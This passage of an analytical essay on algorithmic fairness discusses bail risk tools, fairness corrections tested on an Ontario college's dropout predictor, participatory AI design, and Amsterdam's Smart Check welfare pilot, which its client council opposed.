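| Black defendants released after | 7 of 10 | 27 of 50 | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The release rate rises by 14 percentage points for white defendants and by 7 for Black defendants. An audit of the scores would not reveal this difference, nor would an audit of any single courthouse. The difference is an example of the framing trap in real court records, and the judges' gradual return to old habits is the kind of reaction the ripple effect trap describes.

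The two studies differ mainly because Kleinberg and his co-authors asked how much better decisions could be if a court followed the predictions, while Stevenson observed courts in which judges were free to ignore them. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

Judges also pursue aims that the simulation leaves out. Narayanan cites later work by the same pair, which found that judges who override scores often do so for moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. A simulation that counts only missed court dates and jail places would treat that leniency as an error. In another study he cites, only about 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked.

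Judges may also respond differently to the same score for different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, some with a risk score. The score lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%, though judges might decide real cases differently. The checklist, which is meant for people who build hospital models, includes a question about whether users might interpret a model's output differently for different groups.

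Courts were not necessarily fair before they adopted risk scores. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied judges' release decisions in New York City. A raw gap in release rates between white and Black defendants is hard to interpret, because the groups might differ in their average risk of pretrial misconduct. The economists used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate each group's average risk, then separated out the part of the gap that risk explains. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to the disparate impact of the release decisions themselves.

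A court that abandons its risk tool goes back to decisions like these, so the useful comparison is between the same court with and without the tool. Showing that a tool falls short of perfect fairness is therefore a weak argument for removing it, and showing that an algorithm beats judges in a simulation is a weak argument for buying one. The evidence from Kentucky comes closest to this comparison. Releases there changed modestly, and Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

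### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Institutions often cannot change the tools they buy. Colleges, for instance, buy early warning systems that predict which new students will drop out, so that advisers can contact them. The vendor controls the model, and the college can do little more than adjust its scores. Fairness researchers have published many methods for doing this. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 168,550 records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

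They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a research model of the same general type on the college's data. They did not allow any correction to inspect or retrain this model. They used a quarter of the records, 42,138 students, as the test set. For each correction, they counted wrong flags and misses. A wrong flag takes up an adviser's time on a student who would have finished anyway, and may leave that student feeling singled out. A miss leaves a struggling student off the adviser's list.

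Before any correction, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. The table shows how three of the corrections changed the errors for both groups.

| | Wrongly flagged, among domestic students who succeeded | Wrongly flagged, among international students who succeeded | Missed, among domestic students who did not | Missed, among international students who did not |
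|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | 2% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option | 12% | 2% | 38% | 58% |
| Bias mitigation | 8% | 1% | 44% | 77% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 37% | 50% | 16% | 9% |

The reject option and bias mitigation methods both favour a disadvantaged group, so someone has to specify which group that is. These implementations used the smallest group by default. At this college, that was international students, whom the model already rated as more likely to succeed. The reject option method relabelled borderline international students as likely to succeed and borderline domestic students as unlikely to, which widened the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to 21. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students.

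McConvey and colleagues reran both methods after naming the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option method then cut the gap to 8.6 points, but the model missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its other checks also relied on the group in need of correction being a minority.

Whether international students gained from the original error is debatable. They gained by the metric, which counts a prediction of success as the favourable result. But a flag at this college is meant to bring help, unlike a flag in a bail hearing, and the share of struggling international students who would get no call from an adviser rose from 56% to 77%. McConvey and colleagues accept that neither group size nor predicted success can establish who is disadvantaged, and suggest that students and staff help decide.

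In McConvey and colleagues' clearest example of a misleading metric, a method called MBS was set to equalise how often the model recognised successful women and successful men. It nearly closed the gap, but only by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. They call this "fairness theatre", where the numbers on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect students persist or get worse, and they do not think it requires intent to deceive.

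Group-balanced thresholds produced the most equal flag rates but flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. This problem comes partly from the test's design, because McConvey and colleagues set the target at 50%, while the uncorrected model flagged between 8% and 25% of most groups. A lower target could have equalised the flags with a manageable caseload, although it would still have ignored real differences in how often students in each group finish.

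The other two methods made few changes. One of them, decoupled classifiers, changed 23 predictions when applied to age and none when applied to gender or residency.

Students whose gender the college recorded as unknown fared badly throughout. This category combined non-binary students with people who had declined to answer and people whose data was missing. The uncorrected model wrongly flagged a third of those who succeeded, compared with 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. But the test set included only 42 students in this category, and the published rates imply that 18 succeeded. One more correct prediction would change the error rate by more than five percentage points, so the small gains some methods seemed to produce amount to a single student.

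The study covers one college, and the researchers had no production data to check whether their model's errors resemble the vendor's. They offer the exact percentages only as a sense of scale. Their records lacked usable data on race, disability and income. The college's definition of failure also counts a student who transfers elsewhere the same as one who fails every course, much as the hospital tool used spending as a measure of illness. Because the researchers worked with old records, they could not observe how advisers or students would react to a corrected list. Observing that requires a trial on live cases, such as Amsterdam's pilot with welfare applications.

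The most general finding should hold despite these limits. A correction based on guesses about who is disadvantaged will sometimes be wrong, and a college that sees only the adjusted scores may not notice. McConvey and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that fairness theatre lets an institution appear accountable while the conditions behind the disparities stay in place. Their simulation does not model administrators, so it cannot show whether better-looking results on a dashboard would make them less willing to renegotiate the contract or hire more advisers.

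The claim that fairness work delays deeper reform remains hard to test, as Narayanan warned. Testing it would mean following similar institutions for years, some with fairness corrections and some without, and recording which reforms each one attempted. The hospital and bail studies did not do this either.

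## Attempts to share power: participatory design and the Amsterdam welfare pilot

The patients, defendants and students in those studies had no say in what the software predicted or whether anyone used it. Around 2020, several critics made that exclusion their main subject. In the title of a 2020 *Nature* essay, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri told readers to ask how AI shifts power, not whether it is good or fair. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Kalluri argues that a field that believes it is neutral ends up serving powerful interests, and that researchers should expose systems that concentrate power and build new ones with the communities they affect. A scheduling tool, for instance, could treat men and women identically and still move control over working hours from staff to managers.

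### Who chooses the objective

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe gave this concern a mathematical form. They distinguish "merit", which is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity, from the "outcome" that matters to the person, such as income. Common fairness conditions require people of equal merit to fare equally, so they measure fairness against the decision-maker's own goal. Like Green's error-free risk tool, an employer who predicted productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would satisfy predictive parity, whatever had made some people more productive than others.

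One of their examples has two equally large groups of applicants, with half of each group productive. Members of the advantaged group start with one unit of income and members of the disadvantaged group with none, and a job adds one unit. The employer hires only productive applicants unless the government pays a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group, in which case the employer hires everyone in that group. With 100 applicants per group, the results are:

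| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy: people hired | 50 | 50 |
| No subsidy: share of hires who are productive | 100% | 100% |
| No subsidy: average income afterwards | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Subsidy: people hired | 50 | 100 |
| Subsidy: share of hires who are productive | 100% | 50% |
| Subsidy: average income afterwards | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Hiring satisfies both predictive parity and error-rate parity until the subsidy is introduced, which violates both but halves the income gap. The model leaves out who pays for the subsidy, so it shows that parity and equality can conflict but not that the subsidy is worth its cost.

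The example also shows how parity differs from "algorithmic reparation", which Davis and Williams propose in *The Injustice of Fairness* as a replacement for fairness, centred on repair and redress. A supporter of parity would object that unproductive applicants get jobs in one group and not in the other, while a supporter of reparation would first ask why one group started with nothing. If past discrimination took that group's income, the unequal hiring partly compensates for the loss. Judging this requires historical knowledge that hiring data don't contain, and someone has to decide who is owed, how much, and by whom. The corrections at the Ontario college showed the risk of using software to guess which group is disadvantaged.

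Kasy and Abebe found a similar conflict in the COMPAS data. They estimated how risk scores affected time in jail, then simulated lowering every Black defendant's score by one point and raising every white defendant's by one. This worsened predictive parity, as the gap between the groups in how often a flag was correct grew from 4 percentage points to 12. But the estimated gap in average jail time fell from about 23 days to 12. Perfect prediction would have closed the gap in correct flags but left the jail-time gap at 23 days, while raising average jail time from 44 days to 57. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded traits received higher or lower scores as if by chance, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

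To study power, they reverse the usual calculation. An auditor starts with an institution's decisions and works out how much it would have to value each person's welfare for those decisions to make sense. Suppose a place in a health programme costs 100 units. A hospital gives one to a patient who would gain 50 units of benefit and refuses one to a patient who would gain 200. The hospital must then value each unit of benefit to the first patient at more than 2, and each unit to the second at less than 0.5. These weights identify who benefits from a system but not who controls it, since a generous official could give high weights to people who have no say.

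### Consultation and the power to stop a project

Participatory design tries to give affected people some of that control. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) traces it to labour movements that treated the design of workplace technology as a question of power. Design justice, which Sasha Costanza-Chock set out in a 2020 book of that name, belongs to the same tradition. It uses participation to redistribute authority over design, so that a system's goals follow priorities that communities define.

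Participatory projects differ in what they let participants decide. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four modes of participation. Designers *consult* people by asking for their preferences, *include* them by letting them deliberate over existing options, and *collaborate* by creating options with them. People *own* a project when they control both the process and the result. People who are only consulted can object to a project but cannot end it, as owners can.

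Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and only eight gave them any input into the model, such as its features or objective. None let them rule out AI. Fewer than a quarter of the projects involved the same people more than once, and one interviewee from industry said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects.

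The review could easily have missed vetoes, because it included only papers that described designing an AI system. A project that participants stopped at the first meeting would probably not have led to such a paper. *Participatory AI* (2025), a set of Scandinavian case studies, does include a partial veto. In a project called Wikinsert, discussions with participants led the team to reject automation and avoid building features that nobody wanted. In another case, researchers designed the interface with participants but chose the AI methods alone.

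Companies seem to share even less control. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official guidance with practice. Of 29 organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI, 26 recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision power. But of the 130 AI practitioners they surveyed, 11% cited agency for affected people as a reason for involving anyone. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed had set a system's objectives with users or other affected people. The survey relied on volunteers, mostly from a paid online panel, so the percentages are rough.

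Mushkani mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found that people took part in formulating the problem in 85 of them, and in model development in nine. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. The projects show that early participation is feasible, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

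### Participation as cover

Some critics think weak participation can be worse than none. *ONION* (2025) summarises an influential argument by Mona Sloane and co-authors, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People may work without pay, or without knowing that they are contributing to a system. Sloane and co-authors use the term "participation washing" for superficial participation meant to satisfy lawyers or improve public relations. Critics charge, in the words of *RelAItionship Building* (2025), that such exercises "manufacture consent" for decisions that were never democratic.

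In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) extends her earlier criticism of fairness research to the language of inclusion. When a company admits that its data left people out and promises to do better, the discussion moves to improving the product, and the option of rejecting it disappears. One of her examples is a project that hired low-paid workers to secretly photograph homeless people and students to diversify a face recognition dataset. The dataset became more inclusive, but the people in it gained no power over how their faces were used. Hoffmann adds that inclusion leaves companies with the authority to decide whom to recognise, and earns them praise for doing so.

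Hoffmann chose her examples for their range and doesn't claim that they are representative. She also mentions in a note that, while she was revising the article, IBM said it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to police. These announcements complicate her argument because refusal was evidently still possible in an industry full of talk about inclusion, although she doubted how long the commitments would last.

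The usual reply is to accept the danger and ask for stronger participation. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that participation can bring benefits if its organisers pay attention to context and are clear about who should gain from it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes replacing optional engagement with enforceable rights. It observes that participation has little power over basic choices when it begins after someone has fixed the objectives and the data. An enforceable right would answer Sloane's objection better than a well-run workshop, because officials could not simply ignore the participants.

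### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried many of these remedies together. Its welfare department began designing a tool called Smart Check in 2019, as a national scandal over childcare benefits was breaking. Officials using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The city wanted to do better and gave unusual access to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their joint investigation appeared as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

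Smart Check scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed likely to contain significant errors. Caseworkers had been doing this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and save €2.4 million a year. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

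The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers excluded gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The training data had two problems. Caseworkers' earlier judgements might have been biased, and more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants.

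The city also had to choose a fairness metric. It picked the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the choice mattered:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 14% | 18% |
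| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 40% | 33% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the fourth, its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong for the city's metric. In the earlier two-group example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, a tool could flag 20 people in each group of 100, 16 of them correctly. Each group would then have four wrong flags, and a flag would be equally reliable in both, but the tool would miss 34 people in the group with the higher base rate and four in the other.

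In 2022 the city tested the first model on nearly a year of recent applications. Human experts checked the results, which had no consequences for applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also compared the model with its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that the caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

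To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. They gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others among applications worth investigating, and did the opposite among the rest. The nationality gap almost vanished in testing, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might still leave women with a migration background worse off.

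The live pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse and from April to July according to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its biases reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. Investigations increased, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than before.

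Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. The real figures may have been different, but if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. That gap is within the range of ordinary random variation. Although a pilot of this size could expose a large problem, it couldn't establish that a small one had gone away.

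In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city's register entry for the tool, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claims, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do.

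### The clients who said no

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. The council's objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It then stopped taking part. The city went ahead with the pilot, which the council had no power to stop.

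The council mainly argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was excessive because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 30 of a hypothetical 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A tool that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest applicants would lead to investigations of about 49 honest people, more than the number of fraudulent applicants it caught. Spreading those 49 evenly between men and women, or between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, would not answer the council's objection.

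De Zwart thought no amount of tuning could make the tool legitimate, because the city would still be judging people by data about others' past behaviour. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would use similar data for a different purpose, and Kasy and Abebe want people to examine that choice of purpose.

Others saw the pilot as a successful use of testing, because the city set conditions, measured the results and stopped before the tool became permanent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine it. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that ending the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had already found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed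 that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

The second reading is right about the tool's performance, and it gives some support to using fairness metrics as diagnostics. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because he could not defend a biased algorithm. The council had asked him to stop it some 20 months earlier, but the clients' objection had not been enough. The council's case did not depend on the bias figures, and a successful pilot would not have answered it. If the figures had been good, the city would presumably have continued despite the objections of the people it was screening.

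### What welfare claimants want from AI

A council of 15 people may not represent all claimants, but asking the general public is no substitute. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people across three studies in the United States and the United Kingdom. In two of the studies, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they preferred a public servant or an AI program that decided faster but wrongly rejected more claims. For each week saved, Americans accepted an average increase of 2.4 percentage points in the rate of wrongful rejections, and British respondents accepted 5.

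Claimants were less willing to use AI than non-claimants, by 5.9 points on the scale in the first American study and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants who were asked to predict claimants' answers overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in the United Kingdom, where the researchers paid for accurate predictions. British claimants' predictions of non-claimants' answers were off by less than a point. A well-meaning majority could therefore design a welfare system around preferences that claimants don't have.

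In the British study, the researchers told some respondents that claimants could appeal to a human. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that this slightly increased trust. The study's own paper found no statistically significant effect on people's preferences, even though respondents believed that the appeal was available. However, a line of text about a hypothetical appeal is a weak test, because it does not show how claimants would respond to an appeals office that answered quickly and often ruled in their favour.

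The differences between groups are also modest on a 100-point scale, and the AI programs in these two studies were never more accurate than the public servants. Claimants might feel differently about a tool that made fewer mistakes. Their average preference would still not determine whether they should advise on such a tool or be able to veto it.

The Amsterdam pilot did not test a veto either. One city is enough to show that consultation, an inspectable model and bias tests do not guarantee a fair tool, but not to estimate how often such projects fail. To find out whether binding participation works better, several cities would have to give their welfare clients a decisive vote before development starts, and track applicants both where clients vote no and where the project goes ahead.
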